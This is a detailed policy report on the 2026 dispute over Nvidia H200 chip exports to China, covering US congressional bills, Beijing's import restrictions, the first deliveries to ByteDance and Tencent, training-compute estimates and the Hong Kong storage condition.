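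At a hearing in January 2026, Mast argued that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if Nvidia sold it chips freely, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). Lawmakers and expert witnesses at the hearing doubted that China was about to take the lead as things stood, but they all warned that more American chips could greatly strengthen China's AI and military.

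Supporters reply that the H200 is an older chip and that the government limits how many can go to China. Nvidia described the approvals as "subject to strict conditions and limited volumes". The conditions are strict on paper, but "limited" is harder to defend for nearly 900,000 chips, at least when compared with what China could otherwise obtain rather than with what American companies buy.

Much of the disagreement is about whether production or demand limits Huawei's growth. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, an imported H200 adds to China's total computing power without taking a customer from Huawei. If Huawei's growth depends on orders, each H200 sold to Alibaba or Tencent slows it. In the short run the opponents have the stronger argument, because Chinese companies were short of computing power throughout 2026 and would have used both Huawei's chips and the H200s. The supporters'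 argument is about later years, when Chinese programmers' habits and Huawei's earnings would start to matter. Neither Kessler nor Huang offered an estimate of that effect.

Beijing's restrictions on H200 imports bear on both arguments. Beijing presumably restricts a chip that Chinese companies want because it thinks the chip would hold back domestic suppliers, as the supporters say. But it can also let in enough H200s to ease a shortage while reserving most of the market for Huawei. The United States would then supply the computing power and gain little of the lasting influence over Chinese developers that the sales were meant to secure.

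Two Republican chairmen, Rick Crawford of the House Intelligence Committee and Mast, have cited intelligence in support of the opponents' side. After a classified briefing in April 2026 from the CIA, the National Security Agency and two departments, they said that controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment had strengthened the American lead. The House Intelligence Committee's *Chairmen Crawford Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026) gives their conclusion but not the evidence for it. Mast also sponsored a bill to tighten those controls.

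### The bills in Congress

Before the first licence, Congress dropped the GAIN AI Act, which would have limited chip sales, from the final version of its defence bill. The Senate had passed the act in October 2025 as part of its own version. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Nvidia had lobbied against the act with the White House's support. Another proposal to curb chip sales, the SAFE Chips Act, appeared in early December.

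Mast's bill, the AI Overwatch Act, followed on 19 December. It borrowed from the rules for arms sales, which require the administration to tell Congress about a deal before it goes ahead. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) reported that the draft covered any chip at least as capable as the H20 and gave lawmakers 30 days to respond. Few Republicans criticised Trump's decision openly, but Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reported growing private unease, citing two sources.

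The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 to 2 on 21 January 2026, with one member voting present, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). BIS's new policy had taken effect six days earlier.

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, had tried to stop the bill. He objected more to the loss of presidential power than to any particular limit on chips. He endorsed a post claiming that "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staff were behind the bill, although ArcaMax reported that a Republican chairman had sponsored it and 15 other Republicans had co-sponsored it. Huang objected that the bill would make American companies less competitive, according to Forkast.

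Two related bills also passed the committee. Supporters then attached all three to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, in July 2026. Beijing called the bills a threat to global supply chains, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. In September Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the measures, according to Mills (2026) in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*.

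| Bill | What it would do | Consequence for the H200 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips; restrict Chinese firms' remote use of chips abroad | BIS could still license it, but Congress could intervene |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad | Exported chips would probably need tracking |
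| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, and press allies to do the same | None directly; it would make rival Chinese chips harder to produce |

The Chip Security Act could reduce H200 sales without banning them. Chinese officials had already questioned the H20's security, and a legal duty to track exported chips would give Beijing a much stronger reason to refuse them. Mast argued in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast HFAC Advances Chip Security Act* that the greater danger is chips reaching the Chinese military through smuggling and theft.

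The bills' prospects improved in November 2026, when Huang confirmed a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent and resigned. Warren and the Republican senator Jim Banks, who had asked the Commerce Department in March to suspend or reconsider Nvidia's licences, said the news made the bills more urgent. In The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026), a Reuters report, Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that supports the bills, said the White House was the remaining hurdle and that siding with Nvidia would now harm it. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, had opposed the bills, saying they could hurt American competitiveness and complicate export policy.

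On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three measures in the final defence bill. Faisal described him as the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. Scott then opened a hearing at which Huang acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. Banks reminded Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting the GAIN AI Act and asked why he now supported such legislation. Huang said he did not recall the comment Banks put to him.

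As of 4 December the defence bill still needed final votes in Congress and Trump's signature. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so a president would find it hard to veto over a single provision, and Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggested that Trump might have to bargain. If he signs it in this form, the administration will be unable to license Blackwell chips to China for at least a year and a half, but it will still be able to license the H200, subject to the 30-day wait. If the whole procedure follows the one for arms sales, Congress could stop a licence only by passing a resolution that the president can veto.

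## Beijing's import block and its first exceptions, January to July 2026

In mid-May 2026 about ten Chinese companies had US permission to buy H200s, but none had received any, mainly because the Chinese government would not let the chips in. Washington's terms also caused some of the early delay. On 4 February Bloomberg's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the US government had been willing for about two weeks to approve a licence, but Nvidia had not accepted the conditions. One sticking point was a "Know-Your-Customer" requirement, meant to keep the chips from the Chinese military. Later that month Washington granted a licence for what Nvidia called "small amounts" of H200s for specific customers. From then on, American officials mostly attributed the lack of sales to Beijing.

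### The instructions of January

Chinese officials acted before the US policy was final. In early January they asked some technology companies to halt H200 orders while the government worked out its terms. On 7 January, RTÉ's *China asks some tech firms to halt Nvidia orders* reported that The Information, an American technology publication, also expected Beijing to make companies buy Chinese chips. A day later, Bloomberg's *China to Approve Nvidia H200 Buying as Soon as This Quarter* (2026) cited sources who said officials were preparing to allow purchases for selected commercial uses, but would bar the chip from the military, sensitive government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned enterprises. The two accounts could both be true if the pause was meant to give officials time to write the terms.

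The government took a harder line on 13 January, when officials summoned technology companies and told them not to buy H200s unless necessary. That same week, customs authorities told customs agents, the firms that clear goods for importers, that the chip was not permitted to enter China. One person briefed on the matter said the officials' wording was so severe that it was "basically a ban for now", according to Reuters' *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*. BIS, the US export control office, also published its new licensing policy that week.

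The officials gave no reasons and did not say whether the ban was permanent. Reuters could not establish whether it covered existing orders. Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s at about $27,000 each, or $54 billion in all. Nvidia had 700,000 in stock.

Two sources told The Information that the Chinese government would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as for university research laboratories. The Information's *China Restricts Nvidia Chip Purchases to Special Circumstances* described this as a hardening of Beijing's position, because a week earlier officials had still been considering letting companies buy some H200s if they also bought Chinese chips in a set ratio. Reuters reported that The Information called the directive "deliberately vague" about what counted as necessary. This let officials tighten or relax the policy without withdrawing a written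 order. It also made buying risky, since a company could not know in advance whether officials would accept its reasons.

### Approvals without deliveries

Beijing seemed to relent two weeks later. On 28 January Reuters reported that China had approved its first H200 imports during a visit by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. According to TRT World's version of the Reuters story, *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026), ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent could buy more than 400,000 chips in total, and other companies were waiting for later approvals. The AI developer DeepSeek reportedly won approval two days later.

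The industry and commerce ministries had approved all four companies' purchases, but the NDRC, the state planning body, was still deciding the conditions, according to Reuters' *China conditionally approves DeepSeek to buy Nvidia's H200 chips*. Huang said on 29 January that Nvidia had not been told of any approval and that he believed China was still finalising the licence. At a press conference the same day, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun told a reporter to ask the relevant authorities, according to Wallstreetcn's *China has approved the import of the first batch of NVIDIA H200* (2026).

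On 24 February, David Peters, who oversees export enforcement at the US Commerce Department, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, Bloomberg reported in *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

In March, accounts began to conflict over whether Beijing had approved purchases of the H200. On the 17th, Huang said that Nvidia had licences for "many customers in China", had received purchase orders and was restarting production of the chip. A source familiar with the matter told Reuters that Beijing had also granted licences for many customers. But another Reuters source, at a Chinese company, said Nvidia had told the company it could now place orders, and did not know whether the government had given final approval.

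Five weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a Senate hearing, "We have not sold them chips as of yet." He said the Chinese government had not let companies buy them, according to Reuters' *Nvidia has not yet sold its H200 AI chips to China*. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat who had questioned Lutnick at the hearing, then wrote to him that his testimony appeared to contradict Huang. Coons also asked how many H200s the department had licensed and how many had shipped. His office published the letter on 5 May in *Senator Coons investigates Commerce Secretary Lutnick's statements on Nvidia H200 chip exports* (2026).

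Lutnick was right about deliveries. Later in May Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said the company had not yet earned any revenue from the H200 in China and did not know "whether any imports will be allowed into the country". Beijing may have approved buyers in March without clearing their shipments, or it may have changed its mind later. Reuters reported on 14 May that Chinese companies had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, which suggests a change of mind. A Reuters source said changes on the US side had partly triggered the shift, but Reuters could not establish what those changes were.

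### The summit in May

Trump travelled to Beijing in mid-May to meet Xi Jinping. Huang joined the delegation at the last minute, which raised hopes of a deal on the H200, but none followed. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, told Bloomberg TV on 15 May, "We did not talk about chip export controls at the meeting." He said that whether to let the H200 in was a "sovereign decision" for China, Hunnicutt (2026) reported for Reuters.

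Greer denied only that the two sides had discussed American export controls, so they could still have discussed Chinese import approvals. Trump first told reporters that the issue "didn't come up", according to an account by Fudan University in Shanghai. He said China had not approved the purchases "because they chose not to" and that it wanted to develop its own chips. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, noted that neither government's official summary of the meeting mentioned the rivalry over technology, which most observers had expected to be a priority.

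### The Information's report of 8 July

On 8 July, The Information's *China Plans to Let Top AI Firms Buy Limited Amount of Nvidia H200 Chips* reported that China planned to let some of its biggest AI companies buy a small number of H200s, purchases that would ease a shortage of AI chips. It cited two people with direct knowledge of the plan. Officials had spoken to Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek in the preceding weeks. Reuters' summary of the report, *China plans to let top AI firms buy limited Nvidia H200 chips*, said officials told the companies that they "may soon" receive permission. Bloomberg's summary, published in The Straits Times as *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), said officials told them that they would receive it.

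The reported terms were:

- Beijing was still deciding the number of chips, but the total could be under 200,000, less than half of what the companies had requested earlier in the year.
- Companies could use the H200s only for training, and officials wanted them to favour Chinese chips for inference.
- The H200s could process only public data, and no sensitive material such as Chinese customers' information.
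- Each company had to state how many chips it needed and why, including why a Chinese chip would not do.

The detailed terms all come from The Information. Trivium China's *Beijing rations Nvidia H200 chips to its top AI firms* (2026), a note from a research firm that follows Chinese policy, quotes the limits on quantity and data directly from that outlet. The South China Morning Post's own source confirmed only the general plan, in which the government would let selected companies, including Alibaba, buy limited numbers of the chips, according to Feng (2026) in *Game-changer?*.

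The rule against inference applied to the H200, while the preference for Chinese chips was less strict. TrendForce's *China Reportedly to Allow NVIDIA H200 Imports* (2026) reports that officials directed companies to "prioritize" Chinese processors, including Huawei's, for inference. Companies could apparently keep running models on Nvidia chips they already owned. The data rule would also keep most inference off the H200, since users' requests often contain personal information. It could limit some training too, such as refining a model on customers' conversations. Because the H200 can do both training and inference, officials would have to inspect how companies used the chips or rely on what companies told them.

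The table compares the quantities reported up to July, using the $27,000 price that Reuters' sources gave.

| Quantity | H200s | Value at $27,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese orders, as reported in December 2025 | over 2 million | over $54 billion |
| Nvidia's stock at that time | 700,000 | $18.9 billion |
| Purchases Beijing reportedly approved for three companies in January | over 400,000 | over $10.8 billion |
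| Possible total in July | under 200,000 | under $5.4 billion |

The January approvals and the July plan may be consistent. If the plan's 200,000 chips were less than half of what the companies had requested, the requests totaled more than 400,000, which is also the number Beijing had reportedly approved in January. The ministries may have agreed to the requests in principle before the NDRC cut them. The orders for 2 million chips were much larger, perhaps because companies ordered more than they expected Beijing to allow.

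A total of 200,000 was also small next to the roughly 750,000 chips that the US licences reportedly allowed. Bloomberg pointed out that a single data centre can use more than 400,000 Blackwell chips. If those were B200s, the whole Chinese quota would have had about 22 per cent of that site's processing power, by the measure used in US export rules.

Trivium China would not call the plan final until buyers had paid for the chips and received them. This was reasonable, because the approval reported in March had produced no sales.

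### How import approval reportedly works

China has published no rule on importing the H200, and no application form, list of criteria or deadline for a decision. Even Global Trade Alert's *China* (2026), an entry in a database of governments' trade measures, relies on news reports for the January approvals, which it lists as "in force" from the day they were first reported.

In its application, the Chinese buyer must state the quantity, the purpose, and why it cannot use a Chinese chip. Officials then decide based on the company's own argument, which is hard for some companies to make. For example, if DeepSeek publicly praises Huawei's chips, it weakens its case for needing Nvidia's.

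Accounts differ on which government body approves purchases. In January, Reuters' sources said the industry and commerce ministries approved them and the NDRC set the conditions. By August, Tom's Hardware reported that every purchase needed the NDRC's approval. The procedure may have changed, or the NDRC may have had the final say all along because no purchase could go ahead without its conditions.

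The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology seems to collect information on which chips companies want. In September it asked companies including ByteDance and Alibaba how many RTX PRO 5500s they planned to buy, according to AsiaOne's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to buy new Nvidia chips* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. The RTX PRO 5500 is a different Nvidia chip, built for professional computers, but the request resembles the one companies described for the H200.

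Neither body has said what factors it considers. The questions to companies suggest officials consider whether a Chinese chip could do the work and how much computing power the company needs for training. The reported data rule suggests they also consider what information the chips would handle.

It is unclear whether a buyer must also purchase Chinese chips. In January The Information reported that officials were exploring a fixed ratio of Chinese chips to H200s, and Reuters reported that Beijing had discussed a quota as a condition of approval. Neither reported that the government had adopted one. The terms reported in July include no ratio, but they could have a similar effect, because a company that trained a model on H200s would need other chips to serve it to users, and officials wanted those to be Chinese.

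### Kessler's testimony of 14 July

Six days after The Information's report, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that some H200s had already shipped. "There have been minimal exports of any H200s to China so far," he said, according to Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank that opposes the sales, quoted him in a policy brief as acknowledging "a small quantity of chips".

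Kessler said this in answer to questions. His prepared statement in the hearing record (Kessler 2026, in *FY27 BIS Budget*) does not mention the H200. In it, he asks Congress to raise the budget of the bureau's enforcement unit from $122 million to $301 million and describes the unit's staff as overburdened. He did not publicly give the number of chips or name the buyers, but he said the department had given Congress a confidential list of H200 applications and their status.

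Legis1, a service that covers Congress, valued the approved H200 licences at roughly $10 billion, which would be about 370,000 chips at $27,000 each. BIS records published in November show 879,868 chips approved by May, but that total includes AMD's chips. Legis1 may also have used a different price or period.

Some licensed H200s had therefore reached China before the Financial Times reported deliveries in August. Kessler may have been counting chips that went only to Hong Kong, which US export rules have treated as part of China since 2020. Or he may have been describing the start of the deliveries that the newspaper later reported, which it dated only to "recent weeks". Either way, the exports began after mid-May, when Reuters' sources said that no company had received a chip, and before 14 July.

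### Why Beijing held the chips back

Beijing has never fully explained its restrictions in public. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, responded to the July report by opposing the "politicisation, instrumentalisation, and weaponisation" of technology and trade, but did not explain why China was restricting a chip that the United States had agreed to sell.

The best-supported explanation is that the government was protecting Chinese chipmakers. Chinese chips were weaker than the H200, so many companies would have bought Nvidia's if free to choose. The reported terms fit this motive closely. They allowed the H200 for training, where it was hardest to replace, and reserved inference for Chinese chips, which were more competitive there and which companies such as Baidu already made.

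Lutnick, Trump and Greer all gave the same explanation, but their statements are weaker evidence than the terms. None of them spoke for Beijing, and the administration had a reason to favor this explanation. It had argued that selling H200s would hold back Huawei, and that argument looked sound if the Chinese government feared the same outcome.

The import block contributed to a shortage of computing power in China. By May, the shortage had forced many Chinese AI services to ration their users' access, Hunnicutt reported. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a study of the Chinese debate by ETO, a technology research project at Georgetown University, sets out the case for buying H200s: China had enough ideas and engineers, but too little computing power slowed training. Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai lawyer who works on export controls, told the South China Morning Post that Chinese chips were unlikely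 to fill the gap soon. Analysts in Feng's article saw the July plan as a compromise that would ease the shortage in training while Chinese chipmakers caught up. This explains why Beijing relaxed the block while still trying to protect those chipmakers.

Security fears explain other parts of the policy. Beijing had already raised security doubts about the H20 in 2025, and the H200's detour through the United States for testing gave it a new reason for suspicion. Reuters reported unease in Beijing about tampering or hidden vulnerabilities, although its sources described the detour mainly as a way around the American ban on export fees. No public evidence shows that anyone had tampered with an H200. Still, a government that took the risk seriously would keep the chip out of military and government systems, as Beijing planned to do, and away from sensitive data, as it later required. Wanting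 to help Huawei would not by itself explain why companies training on H200s could not use customers' information.

Dependence on a foreign supplier is a separate security concern, and there is stronger evidence for it. Washington had stopped H20 sales with almost no warning in April 2025, so Beijing knew Washington could do the same with the H200. In the spring of 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued two regulations on supply-chain security. One of Reuters' sources said the regulations had prompted a government-wide search for foreign dependencies in critical technology. This concern leads to the same policy as protectionism, since China could reduce its dependence only by building up its own chipmakers.

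The third explanation is that Beijing was using the block to bargain. In January Reva Goujon of Rhodium Group, a research firm, said Beijing wanted larger concessions on technology controls before Trump's visit, which was then due in April. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argued that Beijing thought Washington was so eager to sell that it would give way on export licences. The German broadcaster DW (2026) quoted both in its Chinese service.

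The May summit was evidence against this view. Trump came to Beijing with Nvidia's chief executive, an obvious opportunity to trade import approvals for looser export controls, yet Greer said the controls had not come up. Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) concluded that easing those controls was no longer a top priority for Beijing. It added that the controls even helped China's drive for self-reliance by pushing companies towards Chinese suppliers.

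Bargaining over other matters is harder to rule out. Washington had postponed a rule that would have restricted exports to thousands of Chinese companies. Reuters reported in June that the Commerce Department had also held off adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to its trade blacklist, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Nobody has tied either decision to the H200. But Trump and Xi were due to meet again in September, and a small opening in July was an easy gesture for Beijing. Trivium China argued that it would let Trump claim a win while China conceded little.

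## The deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, August 2026

Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that a few H200s had gone to China, but he did not publicly name the buyers. The Financial Times named two on 18 August, reporting that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 of the chips in recent weeks and that a few other Chinese technology groups could soon get approval for shipments of a similar size. Its reporter, Zijing Wu, cited two people with knowledge of the matter.

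The chips had reached the companies' facilities in mainland China, according to Techmeme's *Sources*, a technology news digest entry summarising Wu's story. The location matters because Beijing wanted buyers to keep most of their licensed chips outside the mainland. In the first Reuters bulletin on the story, *Nvidia H200 chips reach China in small shipments, FT reports*, Tanna (2026) also wrote that the chips had entered the mainland. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China* casts doubt on the mainland location in its title but gives no evidence.

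### Who could confirm it

Reuters (2026) could not immediately verify the report, and Nvidia did not immediately respond to its request for comment. For context, Reuters could only cite Kessler's testimony about "minimal exports". The two companies' 20,000 chips would fit that description, since they were about 2 per cent of the Nvidia and AMD chips that BIS had approved by May, but most of them probably arrived after he spoke.

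Reuters published its own report on 6 November. According to the version on AsiaOne, three people said that China had let in some H200s in recent months, and one of them said that several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. This is the best support for the August story, because three people described the imports and the mention of several companies fits the Financial Times' expectation that others would follow the first two.

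The number is less certain because it came from one person, who could have been one of the Financial Times' two sources or just repeating what the newspaper had printed. Reuters did not say which companies had the chips, and Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Tencent and Nvidia did not respond to its questions. Three people also told Reuters that small quantities of chips had travelled through intermediaries and indirect routes, but these would hardly account for batches of 10,000.

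If "several" means three to five companies, the mainland had received 30,000 to 50,000 of these chips by early November. That is at most about a quarter of the 200,000 that The Information gave in July as the possible upper limit.

The companies each received about 10,000 chips, even though Tencent's US licence covered twice as many as Alibaba's and the other licences also differed widely. Their needs must have differed too, so the deliveries look more like a standard first ration than a response to each company's request.

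### The dealers' notice

In the week before the Financial Times story, Lenovo and other Nvidia partners told Chinese customers they could resume ordering products containing the H200. Goel (2026), in *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments*, and the Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報), in its summary *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*, both take this from the Financial Times. Each purchase still needed the NDRC's approval.

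Lenovo had held US permission to distribute the chip since May, and Nvidia had about 500,000 H200s in stock, mainly for Chinese customers. The dealers could therefore supply the chip as soon as Beijing allowed imports. Their notice suggests that they had heard of the first import approvals and expected more.

An order taken by a dealer is weaker evidence than a delivery, because the dealer loses little if the NDRC later refuses the order. Huang had announced purchase orders from China in March, but two months later no buyer had received a chip.

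### What 10,000 H200s can train

In a real training job, chips run below their peak speed because they wait for data and for each other. Meta reported reaching 38 to 43 per cent of peak speed when it trained its Llama 3.1 model on H100s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H200s. Assuming 40 per cent, a batch of 10,000 chips could do this much in 30 days:

10,000 chips × 989 × 10¹² operations per second × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 1.03 × 10²⁵ operations

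The European Union's AI Act uses almost the same number, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

The table compares this capacity with the computation used to train six well-known models. The figures for the three Chinese models are based on the sizes in the developers' technical reports and the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Meta published the figure for Llama. OpenAI and xAI did not publish figures for their models, so the table uses estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks training compute.

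| Model | Developer and release | Training operations | Time on 10,000 H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI, July 2025 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 9 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 10 days |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba, April 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 14 days |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 61 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 111 days |
| Grok 4 | xAI, July 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | about 4 years |

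The Chinese models need so little computation partly because of their design. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but computes with only 37 billion of them for each token, while Llama 3.1 uses all 405 billion of its parameters.

The table's estimate of 10 days is close to the 11.6 days calculated from DeepSeek's own records. The company reported using 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, which match the H200 in arithmetic speed but have slower links and less memory. The 11.6 days is how long ten thousand chips would take to run that many hours.

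With one batch, ByteDance or Tencent could repeat the final training run of a leading Chinese model of 2025 in about two weeks. Repeating the largest American run of that year, Grok 4's, would take about four years with one batch, or about five months with 100,000 chips, the allowance that the Financial Times reported.

These comparisons overstate what the batch can do in some ways. Leading models of 2026 probably took more computing than those of 2025, and developers rarely publish the figures. Published figures also usually cover only the run that produced the final model. DeepSeek said its figure left out earlier research and experiments, and a laboratory may use more computing on those than on the model it releases. The estimate also assumes that all 10,000 chips, or 1,250 servers of eight, sit in one cluster. They would be much harder to use for a single job if a company spread them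 over several sites.

### The batch beside the companies' other computing

Ten thousand chips were 10 per cent of the reported US allowance of 100,000, or 13 per cent of the earlier figure of 75,000. Tencent had received about 7 per cent of the 150,000 chips that BIS approved for it, according to the licence records released in November.

ByteDance and Tencent don't publish counts of their chips, but the research firm Omdia estimated that each ordered about 230,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, including H20s. If all of one company's 230,000 had been H20s, adding 10,000 H200s would have increased their combined arithmetic speed by 29 per cent but their combined memory bandwidth by only 5 per cent. The real increase in arithmetic speed was smaller, because some of the earlier chips were faster than the H20 and both companies have bought more since. The batch was still useful for training, but it added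 very little for inference.

The cost was small for companies of this size. At $27,000 each, the price in Reuters' January report, 10,000 chips cost $270 million, or about 1.9 billion yuan at seven yuan to the dollar. Servers, networking and any US duty passed on to the buyer would add to that. Tencent's capital spending, which covers equipment, buildings and other lasting assets, was 31.9 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026 and 52.8 billion in the second, according to Telecompaper's *Tencent records negative free cash in Q2 after surge in AI capex* (2026). It was 19.1 billion in the second quarter of 2025.

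Tencent's capital expenditure then rose to 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter, more than six times the figure of a year earlier, according to *腾讯：资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news service 第一财经. Tencent's 10,000 H200s would account for about 2 per cent of that quarter's spending, and it could have bought 100,000 for less than 25 per cent.

ByteDance is privately held and does not publish comparable accounts. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that ByteDance had provisionally planned capital spending of 160 billion yuan for 2026, including about 85 billion for AI processors. The H200s would take up about 2 per cent of the processor budget. Permission therefore limited both companies' purchases far more than money did.

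Prices in the unofficial market suggest that Chinese buyers would have paid much more than Nvidia's reported price of about 190,000 yuan for the chip alone. One person told Reuters that by the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is more than 750,000 yuan for each chip and its share of the server.

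Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weaker than the H200 and which US rules allowed. The cards had a combined list price of over $35 billion, while the 20,000 H200s were worth about $540 million.

American companies were working on a much larger scale. Bloomberg in July cited a data centre size of 400,000 Blackwell chips. If those were B200s, the data centre would have about 90 times the processing power of one batch of 10,000 H200s. Anthropic said in October 2025 that a deal for Google's chips would bring it well over a gigawatt of computing capacity in 2026. The H200s in one batch draw 7 megawatts at full power. Even if the rest of the equipment doubled that, the batch would need less than 1.5 per cent of a gigawatt.

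Meta used up to 16,000 H100s to train Llama 3.1 in 2024. Two years later, ByteDance and Tencent each received fewer than 16,000 H200s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s.

### What Tencent and ByteDance needed the chips for

Goel wrote that most Chinese AI companies still relied on Nvidia for training even as they moved inference to domestic chips. This fits Beijing's reported condition that they use the H200 only for training. ByteDance, which makes the Doubao chatbot, holds no public earnings calls, so much less is on record about its plans than about Tencent's.

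Tencent's executives spoke to analysts on 12 August, six days before the Financial Times story. James Mitchell, the chief strategy officer, said the first priority for capital spending was to train larger and better versions of Tencent's own family of models, Hunyuan, over the following months, according to 黄 (2026), in *同比大增176%！腾讯二季度资本开支近528亿元加速AI算力布局*. The second priority was inference for Hunyuan and for the other models behind WorkBuddy, Tencent's AI assistant for office work. The company was training a larger version of its Hy4 model and expected to release it later that year.

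The H200 suited the first of these priorities. If the deliveries came in July or early August, they arrived while Tencent was training that model, though nothing on record connects the deliveries to the training.

At the time, Tencent expected to have ample GPUs (the type of processor that includes Nvidia's accelerators) and ASICs (chips designed for one kind of task) by the end of 2026 and in 2027. 郑 (2026), in *二季度资本开支翻倍增长，马化腾称要构建“全新的腾讯”*, reported that it planned to use them to rent out more computing power. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said the company could resell the computing power it had ordered some months earlier for a profit of more than 30 per cent.

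Lau said this to reassure investors, because computing purchases had pushed Tencent's free cash flow for the quarter to minus 13.8 billion yuan. If Tencent's AI products failed, the company could rent out the equipment. The same profit margin is also evidence of the shortage, since buyers pay such a premium only when they cannot get computing power elsewhere.

Demand for inference was growing quickly as well. Tencent reported in its results announcement, *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三个月及九个月业绩公布* (2026), that by November WorkBuddy had more than 10 million daily users, who together used over 100 trillion tokens a day. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. Running a model takes a third as much arithmetic per token as training it, so one day of WorkBuddy traffic on a model of V3's size would need more than twice the arithmetic of V3's whole training run. The true figure is lower because services reuse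 saved calculations for text they have already processed. Still, demand on this scale helps explain why Beijing could admit the H200 for training and leave Chinese chipmakers a very large market.

The tone had changed by Tencent's next call, on 18 November. Nvidia had said the day before that it had stopped shipping the licensed chips, and Washington had moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely. CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) quotes Lau as saying that the new rule "sets everyone back in China". His comments concerned the remote-access ban, according to ServerNews' *Tencent* (2026), a Russian summary of a report by The Register.

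Lau told analysts that Chinese companies now had less access to advanced computing, whether they rented it abroad or built it themselves. He said training would suffer and Tencent's next model might take longer to appear, and he called the restrictions "unfortunate" (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). Tencent presumably still had the 10,000 H200s, but they were evidently not enough to rule out a delay.

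He was much less worried about inference, which he said Chinese suppliers could fully support. Mitchell added that Tencent had not yet seen any harm to its cloud business. In its results announcement, the company partly attributed faster growth in cloud revenue to the extra computing power it had assigned to AI model services and GPU rental. A company short of every kind of chip would be unlikely to rent more of them out, so Tencent was probably short of chips fast enough to train its largest models, including those it could use only by renting abroad.

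Tencent executives said on the November call that capital spending would stay near its peak through 2027, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026). Lau expected equipment to be much cheaper in 2028 and predicted that all Chinese AI companies would eventually rely on domestic chips.

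## The chips kept in Hong Kong, August to November 2026

ByteDance and Tencent each had US permission to buy far more H200s than the 10,000 that reached their mainland sites in August. The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia was "stuck" with half a million chips*, a summary of the Financial Times report, reports that the Chinese government required buyers to keep most of the hardware outside the mainland. Regulators told the companies they could send the chips to Hong Kong and use them there.

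This Hong Kong condition comes from the same unnamed sources as the reports of the deliveries, and no Chinese authority has published it. The Reuters summary in Deccan Chronicle omits the word "most", which implies that all the chips had to stay outside the mainland. "Most" fits the facts better, because a company that brought in 10,000 chips out of an allowance of 100,000 would leave 90% of them outside.

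### A purchase without an import

Hong Kong is part of China, but its Basic Law, in force since 1997, makes it a separate customs territory. It runs its own customs service, and goods that cross from Hong Kong to the neighbouring city of Shenzhen enter the mainland as imports. The January instruction from mainland customs that H200s could not enter applied at that border, which chips kept in Hong Kong do not cross.

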